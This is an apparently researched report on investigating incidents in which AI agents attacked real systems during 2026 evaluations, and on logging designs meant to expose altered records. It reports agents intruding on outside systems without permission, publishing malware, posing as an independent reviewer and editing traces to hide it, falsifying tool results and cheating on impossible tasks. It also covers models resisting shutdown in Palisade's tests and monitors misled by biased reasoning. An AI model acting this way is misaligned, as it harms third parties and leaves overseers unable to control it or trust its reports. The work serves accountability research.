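The AI readers that METR names all belong to the GPT-5.6 family, so they may share blind spots. A model from another developer would have been a useful comparison. The investigators could also have read random excerpts that the model had marked as containing nothing of interest, since checking only what it reports reveals its false alarms but not the cases it missed. They did read some random passages, but METR doesn't estimate how much the searches overlooked. Even so, METR is probably right that the same investigation could not have been done in six days without AI readers.

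### How independent was it?

Critics first objected to the investigation's scope. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research and so is not an outsider to the project, said it "only covered a small part" of what had happened. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, compared the investigation's terms with those in other industries, saying that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

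OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and that the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry". The investigators also praised the arrangement. OpenAI had shared more data whenever its first selection proved inadequate, and had let them question nine of its researchers.

The critics are right about the report's scope, and the report lists what it leaves out. It is harder to assess how much editorial control OpenAI had. METR says OpenAI's feedback led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, it adds that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits that these considerations affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive claims. The first-page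 statement about redactions covers information that OpenAI removed, but not how the emphasis shifted between drafts. It therefore seems sensible to rely more on the report's factual claims than on its emphasis.

METR had worked under tighter terms before. In its review of OpenAI's safety tests for the gpt-oss-120b model, METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. This gave OpenAI more control than a right to make marked redactions would have.

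METR published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder summarises what METR asked for, and METR's August report shows how much of that the investigators got.

| METR's proposal | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
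| complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct the incident | about 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main board |
| interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| searches of the training data for similar incidents | excluded |
| whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes | excluded |
| weeks or months for a full investigation | six days on site, plus drafting elsewhere |

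The proposal also allows for narrower first investigations that establish basic facts quickly, and the August work fits that description. METR calls its answers preliminary.

The biggest gap concerns what caused the behaviour. OpenAI added a question about the test's role, but the role of training stayed out of scope. METR says that the test, ExploitGym, did contribute, because its impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, which led many of them to Artifactory and then to the message board. The transcripts fit this explanation well, but nobody has tested it. A direct test would give the same model only solvable tasks and count how many agents still looked for ways to cheat. METR could not use that model, a prototype that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

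## Finding out what an agent knew and why it acted

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote beforehand that they had no permission to do so. In two other sets of tests in 2026, the agents' actions were just as clear, but it was much harder to tell whether they knew that the people and companies they attacked were real. Better isolation or a clearer prompt could stop an agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise. If an agent knows the company is real and attacks it anyway, isolation only hides the problem. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, an agent's awareness may also affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, although it does not by itself settle any legal question of intent.

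### Ten runs at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they searched all 122 runs of the evaluation with automated transcript scans and manual expert analysis.

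They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are uncertain because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped. OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. The error may have contributed to the behaviour, but AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

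In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. After someone publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to AISI's summary of its reasoning. Willison (2026) reproduces the diagram of these events from AISI's technical report.

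This is strong evidence that the agent intended to deceive whoever read the comment, but it doesn't show whether the agent thought the reader was a real person or a character in the exercise. AISI describes its evidence as mixed and says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, so an investigator who read only the final version of the GitHub page could have missed part of the deception.

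### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

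In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the earlier search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. In its September reassessment, Anthropic reports that the wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

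In every case the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, which was wrong because of a configuration error. The prompts asked it to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym, and set no limits on where it could look. The three models in the July report responded differently when they met real systems:

| Model | What it did | What its reasoning text said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; downloaded and changed user records | the company was real, but part of the exercise |
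| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software; 15 outside systems installed it | the internet was simulated |
| internal research model | broke into systems near its assigned target | the internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value. It wrote that the models had held false beliefs about their surroundings, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in how the models behave). By 31 August its view had changed, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists "motivated reasoning" among the causes, alongside poor operational security. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

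It still could not establish whether Mythos 5's stated belief was genuine. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but found several reasons to doubt that its confidence was justified. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

### What reasoning text leaves out

A model's reasoning text can omit something that influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures how often this happens. The researchers gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The hint could be a remark that a professor favours that answer, or a note that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked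 whether its reasoning text acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

They also trained models in six environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

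An investigator can treat an influence missing from the reasoning text like a missing log entry. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the comment on the issue page in the build example influenced run 4417, and that an influence on such a model appears in its reasoning text 25% of the time. If the comment doesn't appear there, the probability that it influenced the run falls only from 50% to about 43%. This calculation assumes that false influences never appear in the reasoning text.

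The 25% figure may be too pessimistic for long agent tasks, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down but can't easily plan an intrusion that way. METR argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which found that when hints were too complicated to use without written reasoning, the models almost always revealed that they were using them. A chain of thought is therefore fairly good evidence of how an agent carried out a difficult plan, and weaker evidence of what prompted it.

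Mythos 5's transcript has a different problem. The model did discuss whether the internet was real, but it kept wrongly concluding that it was not. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this worry because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. An investigator can check both reasons without knowing what the model believed, and both were bad, since the certificates were genuine and the date was right.

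Anthropic tested how the model handled such evidence by showing each tool result from the run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results likely came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly read a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of all actions. This gap somewhat overstates the model's bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, and they had not read the prompt saying there was no internet. That prompt gave the model good reason to distrust one odd result, but not to dismiss nearly all of them for the whole run.

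Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points, asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems, and sampled answers. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to about 88% of the answers acknowledged a possible real impact. By the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. The share then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, which replaced the older conversation with a summary. An investigator who asks whether the agent knew therefore needs to specify a point in the run, because someone who questioned the model only at publication would have concluded that it had no doubts.

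The wording of the question also affected the answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under the standard wording, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time. These answers come from new samples, so they don't record what the model was thinking during the original run. But they contradict one another, so at least some are not honest reports of a stable belief.

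Biased reasoning can also mislead a reader. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because the reasoning text led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about half. METR's AI readers had a similar weakness. It seems sensible to read the actions first, form a view of what happened, and only then read the agent's explanation.

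### Changing the instructions

Researchers can test a suspected motive by changing an agent's instructions and checking whether its behaviour changes. The best-known attempt began with a claim about self-preservation. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems and access to a shell. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the machine would shut down before they had finished. Palisade counted how often they interfered with the shutdown.

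In Palisade's tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, and another OpenAI model, codex-mini, interfered in 12 of 100. Many readers took these results as evidence that the models wanted to survive.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent the model from finishing, but it didn't specify which took priority. When they added that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped interfering with it.

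Palisade then ran a much larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. It varied how strongly and clearly the prompt asked the model to allow the shutdown, and whether the request appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. How often models interfered with the shutdown depended heavily on these details, but some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

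Ambiguity therefore explains the behaviour of some models but probably not all. The later results don't establish that survival is a goal either, because a model whose only goal is to finish its maths problems would also resist a shutdown. Researchers could separate the two goals by comparing shutdowns that interrupt a task with shutdowns that come after the model has finished. A model whose only goal is the task should not resist a shutdown after finishing it.

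Before concluding that an agent disregarded a boundary, an incident investigator should find out whether anyone had told the agent where the boundary was. AISI's agents had no explicit rule about how to use the internet, and Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

### Replaying a run with one input changed

Palisade's experiments measure how a model tends to behave in a situation researchers designed. To investigate a particular incident, an investigator does better to start from that incident's transcript. They cut the transcript just before the action in question, change or remove one input, and let the model continue. They also let it continue from the unchanged version, then compare how often the action occurs in each.

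In the build example, the replay would start just after run 4417 opened the issue page, with the comment in one version and without it in the other. Everything else would stay the same, including the error message, the settings file and the run's earlier reasoning.

One replay of each version would establish very little, given how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the action occurs in a share p₁ of n replays with the input and p₂ of n replays without it, the effect and its approximate margin of error are:

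```
effect = p₁ − p₂
margin ≈ 2 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )
```

Suppose the agent opens the billing repository in 14 of 20 replays with the comment and 8 of 20 without it. The effect is 30 percentage points, but the margin of error is also about 30 points, so the comment may have made no difference. If the agent opens it in 70 of 100 replays with the comment and 40 of 100 without it, the effect is the same but the margin of error falls to about 13 points.

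A single run can be misleading, as one involving Anthropic's internal research model shows. In July, Anthropic said that this model, its most recent, had stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic said this fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better, but warned against drawing firm conclusions. It later replayed the run from that moment, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. At that rate, an investigator who made ten replays would have had a 57% chance of seeing no stops.

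Evidence that the company was real contributed to the stop. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one or made other details look fake, the model never stopped. It always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real. But it also stopped in 14% of replays when the inserted statement was neutral, compared with 5.5% when Anthropic inserted nothing. This difference may be due to chance, or inserting any text may have changed the model's behaviour, so replays with inserted text need to be compared with replays that have a neutral insertion.

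Replay helped show whether Opus 4.7's decision to continue depended more on the target being real or on having permission. At the point where the model found the real company, it acted against the company's site in about 69% of unchanged replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate (67%). A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. Permission evidently affected the model's behaviour more than whether the target was real. Its answers to follow-up questions support this. In 75% of them it said it was authorised, but when Anthropic asked who had given the authorisation, it always conceded that nobody had.

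Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic added technical details that made the environment look more real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside its environment just as often, about 45% of the time. This suggests that what it wrote about the simulation had little influence on what it did. But "might be real" could mean anything from a faint doubt to near certainty. When the output included a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish.

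Anthropic also inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that the model continues partly because it has already been continuing. Momentum would be a cause of the action but not a goal, so an investigator who looks only for goals could miss it.

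Having no way to stop a task may also matter. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried to abort the task, but a configuration error blocked the command. The model tried to abort seven more times and, between attempts, broke into a third party's system. Its attempts to abort are better evidence that it was willing to stop than anything it could have written afterwards.

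Replay has important limits. In Anthropic's longer replays, a language model stood in for the outside systems and made up the tool results, and other models graded most of the outcomes. The transcript up to the cut contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. An investigator also needs access to the same model, and METR had no access to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

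Building a new scenario avoids the inherited transcript, but the model may recognise that the scenario is fake. In 150 runs of a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model wrote, correctly, that some or all of what it encountered was fake, so the test can't show what these models would do if they were convinced that real people would be harmed.

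### Looking at the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word, might reveal something it does not write in its reasoning text or its answers to questions. Anthropic used two tools to examine activations in the PyPI incident. A natural language autoencoder turns a set of activations into a paragraph of ordinary text. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

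The word scores hinted that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. Where it described its environment as simulated, without hedging, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations also hinted at doubt, indicating something real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the reasoning mentioned a simulation. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder's text described a real Stripe checkout page that had loaded.

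The model seems to have known more than it admitted, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Even an accurate description could reflect the page's content rather than a belief that the page was real, because a real Stripe page contains many details that a model would associate with real payments. It would help to know how often the autoencoder produces such descriptions when the page really is simulated.

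Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation and found them in 103 (about 4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. In some, the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the tool may only have been describing the text, because the model was in fact writing an argument that would let it continue. For the internal research model, Anthropic compared answers that justified continuing with answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop. The sign appeared in 10 of 210 answers that justified continuing and did not reliably appear in those that chose to stop. This comparison is a useful control, but the sign appeared in too few answers to give strong evidence.

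Anthropic treats none of these readings as decisive, and says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is reasonable for now. The activations did not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was on the real internet, let alone that this knowledge influenced its decision to publish. They are most useful alongside the replays and the contradictory answers, which give separate reasons for similar doubts.

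### Public traces with no transcript

All of these methods require the transcript or the model, and often both. Outsiders who come across an agent's activity on the public internet usually have neither. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, publishes such cases in its *Incident Investigations*. Several concern urlquery, a website that opens web addresses for anyone who submits them and publishes the results, so strangers can see an agent's requests there later.

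Three posts from October 2026, all on the volunteer section of Transluce's site, show how much the available evidence can differ. One describes searches of historical newspapers across five archives as a possible new task for agents. Another describes two workflows that used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. One workflow split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown in both posts. The third post names models from three developers, including Grok 4.5, that tried to register with the EPA, the US environmental regulator, and to get past checks meant to block bots. The post reports no established case of a model getting past such a check.

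The model in the Garner case is unknown, but the evidence supports a limited finding about purpose. Transluce connects the analysis to a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard test questions, so somebody or something was apparently trying to answer it. The addresses alone can't show whether a company was testing a model, a user had asked for help, or an agent had chosen the method itself. The code might have been split to get around a length limit or to avoid notice, and investigators can't tell which without the instructions and reasoning.

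The operator could probably learn much more with little effort by searching its transcripts for a few of the 42 addresses, which are distinctive enough that the search should find the run. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents in a similar way, through a server's hostname. The transcript would also show what the agent had been asked to do.

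## Proposed records that expose gaps and alterations

The investigators in these cases worked from records not designed to withstand a dispute. OpenClaw's owner can edit its transcripts, Copilot's log left out some reads, and agents had falsified tool results in some of the July 2026 transcripts. In 2026, several groups of researchers proposed records that would make such problems easier to detect. Many of the proposals use a hash chain, which security engineers already used in audit logs in the 1990s.

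### A chain of five records

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on all the records before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash algorithm, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version that uses the standard algorithm SHA-256. Its checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first record that doesn't match.

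Suppose a company keeps five records of the build repair in this way, and someone later changes the third to hide the visit to the billing repository. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. run 4417 starts | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2. run opens the issue page | 9a07 | 9a07 |
| 3. run reads the ~~billing~~ web-shop repository | e2b4 | 71d8 |
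| 4. run adds `rates.yaml` | 0f6d | c35a |
| 5. build passes | b890 | 2e11 |

Records 4 and 5 are unchanged, but their recalculated hashes no longer match the stored ones because each calculation includes the previous hash. Replacing e2b4 with 71d8 would only move the first mismatch to record 4. To hide the change, the person has to replace all three hashes. The log is then consistent again, and only someone who had kept a copy of b890 elsewhere could detect the change.

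### What a chain cannot detect

Cutting records off the end is even easier. If someone deletes records 4 and 5, the remaining three still form a valid chain, and the log looks as if it had stopped earlier. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured this weakness by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but not at the last event, which had no event after it.

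The remedy is to store the latest hash and the number of records somewhere else. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proposes saving both in a checkpoint, as part of its safeguards for agents that work in a loop. If the log later has fewer records than the checkpoint counted, some have been lost. This check doesn't cover records added after the latest checkpoint, so more frequent checkpoints leave fewer records unprotected.

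Whoever controls the log can rewrite all of it and calculate a new chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genome designs made with AI agents, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness, because the same administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. Calculating the chain with a secret key stops an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key, but an operator with both write access and the key can still forge a valid chain. The operator could keep two versions, one for a customer and another for a regulator, and each would pass the check.

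A hash chain, like a single hash, can't expose a record that was false when the system wrote it, such as the falsified tool results in July. It also covers only the records added to it, so Copilot's audit log would have passed every check despite the missing reads.

### Proving that one record is included

Checking a record against the last hash of a chain requires every later record, which may be a great deal of data and may contain secrets. A **Merkle tree** avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of results, until one hash remains, called the root. With four records:

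```
a = H(r1)    b = H(r2)    c = H(r3)    d = H(r4)
left = H(a || b)          right = H(c || d)
root = H(left || right)
```

To prove that the tree includes record 3, its owner hands over the record and two hashes, d and left. The other party calculates c from the record, then right from c and d, then the root from left and right, and compares the result with a copy of the root obtained earlier. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For a tree of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and the other records stay private.

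The proof covers only the records the owner shows. A company could prove that its log includes a manager's approval without disclosing that the manager withdrew it two entries later.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that combines both structures. It chains the events and builds a tree for every 100 of them. It then uses a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers store, to publish a hash covering the new root and all earlier roots. With the trees added, the prototype detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the test, but this result depends on the stored trees staying intact. The test log also divided exactly into batches of 100, so every event belonged to a finished tree. The latest events in a real log often would not. Only publishing the hashes exposed a log with two versions, and it did so in all ten trials.

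### Which questions a log can settle

An unaltered log may still lack the information an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides what an audit requires into five dimensions. The examples in the last column apply them to the build case.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | A log that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| action recoverability | What happened? | shows that a command ran, but not its arguments |
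| lifecycle coverage | In what context? | omits that a policy check had blocked the run's first attempt |
| policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | has no field for approval to read billing code |
| responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | names the token, but neither run 4417 nor Dana Ruiz |
| evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | lets any administrator edit old entries |

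Most dimensions have one measure of whether evidence exists and another of how good it is. A log that records all 50 tool calls, but only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct each call, has 100% coverage and 20% fidelity.

The policy dimension allows three results: the action complied with the rule, the action broke it, or the log has too little information to tell. If no record has a field for approval, nobody can tell from the log whether run 4417 had permission, however many other events the log contains. A company can write down its rules before an incident and check that the log has every field each rule needs.

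Evidence integrity has four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. Even at the top level, an operator who has the signing key can rewrite a log and sign it again. Keeping a copy of the last hash outside the operator's control would add more protection than moving from hash chains to signatures.

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three tools of their own, each tested separately. The first, Agent Audit, scans source code for security faults. It reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. The findings don't measure how auditable the projects are, but Nian and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on the problem, reasoning that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce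 trustworthy records. However, the count may include many false alarms. Only 134 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier, and when the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed, chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a model takes seconds to respond. Aegis records which agent made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the request.

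The third tool is for cases where the logs are gone and only the finished text survives. While each agent writes, the tool slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later use these patterns to estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, the method scored 21 to 24% at identifying agents, against 0 to 4% for other methods. The score seems to be stricter than a count of correct answers, because the other methods fell well below the 17 to 25% that random guessing among four to six agents would get. If it were a simple count, the method would do no better than guessing. The method shows only which agent wrote each passage and the order of the passages. It can't recover a deleted tool call,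 it works only if the operator set it up beforehand, and nobody has tested it against someone trying to erase the patterns.

Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of one system along all five dimensions.

### Comparing the agent's account with intercepted calls

None of the five dimensions covers why an agent acted. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record in which the agent states its reasons in fixed fields, so that a company can search and compare them across thousands of runs. The paper's example is a cloud provider's agent investigating why users can't connect to a database.

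The record opens with the agent's version, the request that started it, the authority it acts under and the documents it retrieved. Each step then has four main parts:

- **Intent:** check the listeners, the programs that accept database connections, to find the failing machine.
- **Tool call:** the exact command and its output, which shows no listener on machine 3.
- **Observation:** the missing listener explains the failed connections.
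- **Inference:** the underlying cause is still unknown, so investigate machine 3.

A separate file records each version of the agent's plan and the step that led to each revision. The final verdict, that machine 3 had run out of memory, comes with a list of the steps that support it and the explanations the agent rejected.

The agent writes the reasons itself, so they may be wrong or invented afterwards. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this and propose to check at least the actions independently. One program sits between the agent and its tool servers and copies every request and response. Another logs shell commands, and a third watches for file changes. The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them. After the run, a script compares them with the agent's own record.

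| Agent's record | Intercepted record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| searched in region Montreal | search request for region Ashburn | the inputs differ |
| checked the network settings | nothing | the agent invented the action, or the interceptors missed it |
| nothing | deleted a file | the agent left out an action |

Vispute and Kadam describe the mismatch in the first row as the kind of error their deployment produced. The other two rows are invented examples. An investigator can find such errors without deciding whether the agent was careless or dishonest. The comparison can also help check an agent's stated reasons, though only to a limited extent. For example, an agent that claims to have ruled out a network fault should have run a network test.

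The script condenses its results into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. A run with 200 accurately reported calls and one hidden deletion would still score close to 1, so investigators should look at the individual mismatches first. The interceptors also miss some activity. If an agent runs a Python program that contacts a website, the shell log shows that Python started but not what the program did. The paper says the agent cannot switch off the shell logger, but the shell is bash, which has a built-in command that normally does this. The log should at least capture that command before it takes effect.

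Vispute and Kadam have written a reference implementation and tried it on one agent in production. They report no measured fidelity scores. They plan to have experts rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps and to measure how often the agent's record and the intercepted calls agree.

### Rebuilding dependencies from a chronological log

Few existing agents keep such detailed records, so investigators will often have only a chronological list of tool calls. Neighbouring calls may be unrelated, and a call may depend on a file from fifty steps earlier. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that reconstructs these dependencies as a graph of actions and data, much like the PROV drawing of the build case.

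The program first collects identifying strings from each tool's output, such as filenames, web addresses and storage identifiers. If a later call's arguments contain one of these strings, the program links the earlier output to that call. It then looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as a shared number, search term or column name, and stores these as candidates. Finally, a language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The program rejects any change that refers to a nonexistent item or makes an action depend on something later. The finished graph labels exact links, candidates and the model's edits.

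These labels would help in the build case. If run 4417 copied `rates.yaml` from the downloaded billing repository, the file's path would appear in both steps and produce an exact link. The issue page and the copy command might share only the word "billing", which would make the page a candidate. If the build log also contained the word, the graph would have two candidates, so the investigator would see that the cause of the visit was unresolved.

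Even an exact link shows only that the same string appeared twice. The model might have taken it from somewhere else, such as the user's instruction. The graph can also miss a real influence, since an agent that avoids a folder because it read a warning may leave no shared string.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on a physics calculation and a set of gene-analysis runs. In the physics case, the graph showed several constants feeding into one intermediate result, which the agent then used in two further calculations. These examples show that the graphs can be readable, but they don't establish accuracy. The researchers have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs and call early results promising, but they give no figures. To start, they would need to report only the share of the 234 links that the prototype finds and the share of the prototype's links that are correct. The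 prototype's advantage for investigators is that it works on existing logs, but it treats those logs as true, so a falsified tool result would enter the graph like any other.

### When the recorded system may work against the investigator

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the parties under investigation produce the record. Its design accounts for agents that expect an investigation and write misleading reasons, and for a party that controls part of the logging and omits entries.

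HANSARD would place recorders, called witnesses, wherever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. The witnesses regularly publish hashes of their logs, which makes it hard to renumber the entries afterwards. An action that never passes a witness gets no number and leaves no gap, so the operator has to list the unwatched routes in advance.

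Numbering helps only if an investigator knows which logs should exist. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives each record identifiers for the related records before and after it. An auditor with only some of the records can then tell a missing record from a step where nothing happened, and can set limits on what the agent may have done. In a thousand simulated workflows, these limits never excluded an action that had taken place. That result alone doesn't show that the limits are useful, because limits that included everything the agent had permission to do would also pass.

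HANSARD's most original part deals with harm that several agents could each have caused. Suppose agent 1 sends a customer list to an outsider, and agents 2 and 3 would have sent it if agent 1 had not. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so each can appear blameless. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect attribution laundering. They would replay the incident with different agents removed and calculate:

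```
v(S) = P(harm) − P(harm with the agents in S removed)
ρ    = [ v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone) ] / v(all agents)
```

In the example, v is 0 for each agent alone and 1 for all three together, so ρ is 1, meaning that the group produced the harm although no single agent was necessary. If instead agent 1 had found the list, agent 2 had packed it and agent 3 had sent it, removing any one of them would have prevented the harm. Each v would then be 1, and ρ would be (1 − 3) / 1, or −2.

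To identify individual causes, the investigator replays the incident while holding some agents to what they actually did. Agents 2 and 3 sent nothing. If they also send nothing in the replay, removing agent 1 prevents the harm, so agent 1 is a cause. The method works less well if all three agents sent the list. Removing any one of them then leaves the harm in place because the other two still send it, so no agent counts as a cause on its own, although ρ is still 1. A high ρ also doesn't show that anyone planned to avoid blame, because engineers often install backup agents to keep a service running.

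HANSARD grades findings by the evidence behind them:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest permitted finding |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | a plausible story based on the log | a hypothesis |
| E1 | a protected log with checks for alterations and gaps | what the log recorded |
| E2 | E1 plus replays with a stated margin of error | what caused the harm |
| E3 | E2 plus independent witnesses in separate organisations | which person or organisation was responsible |

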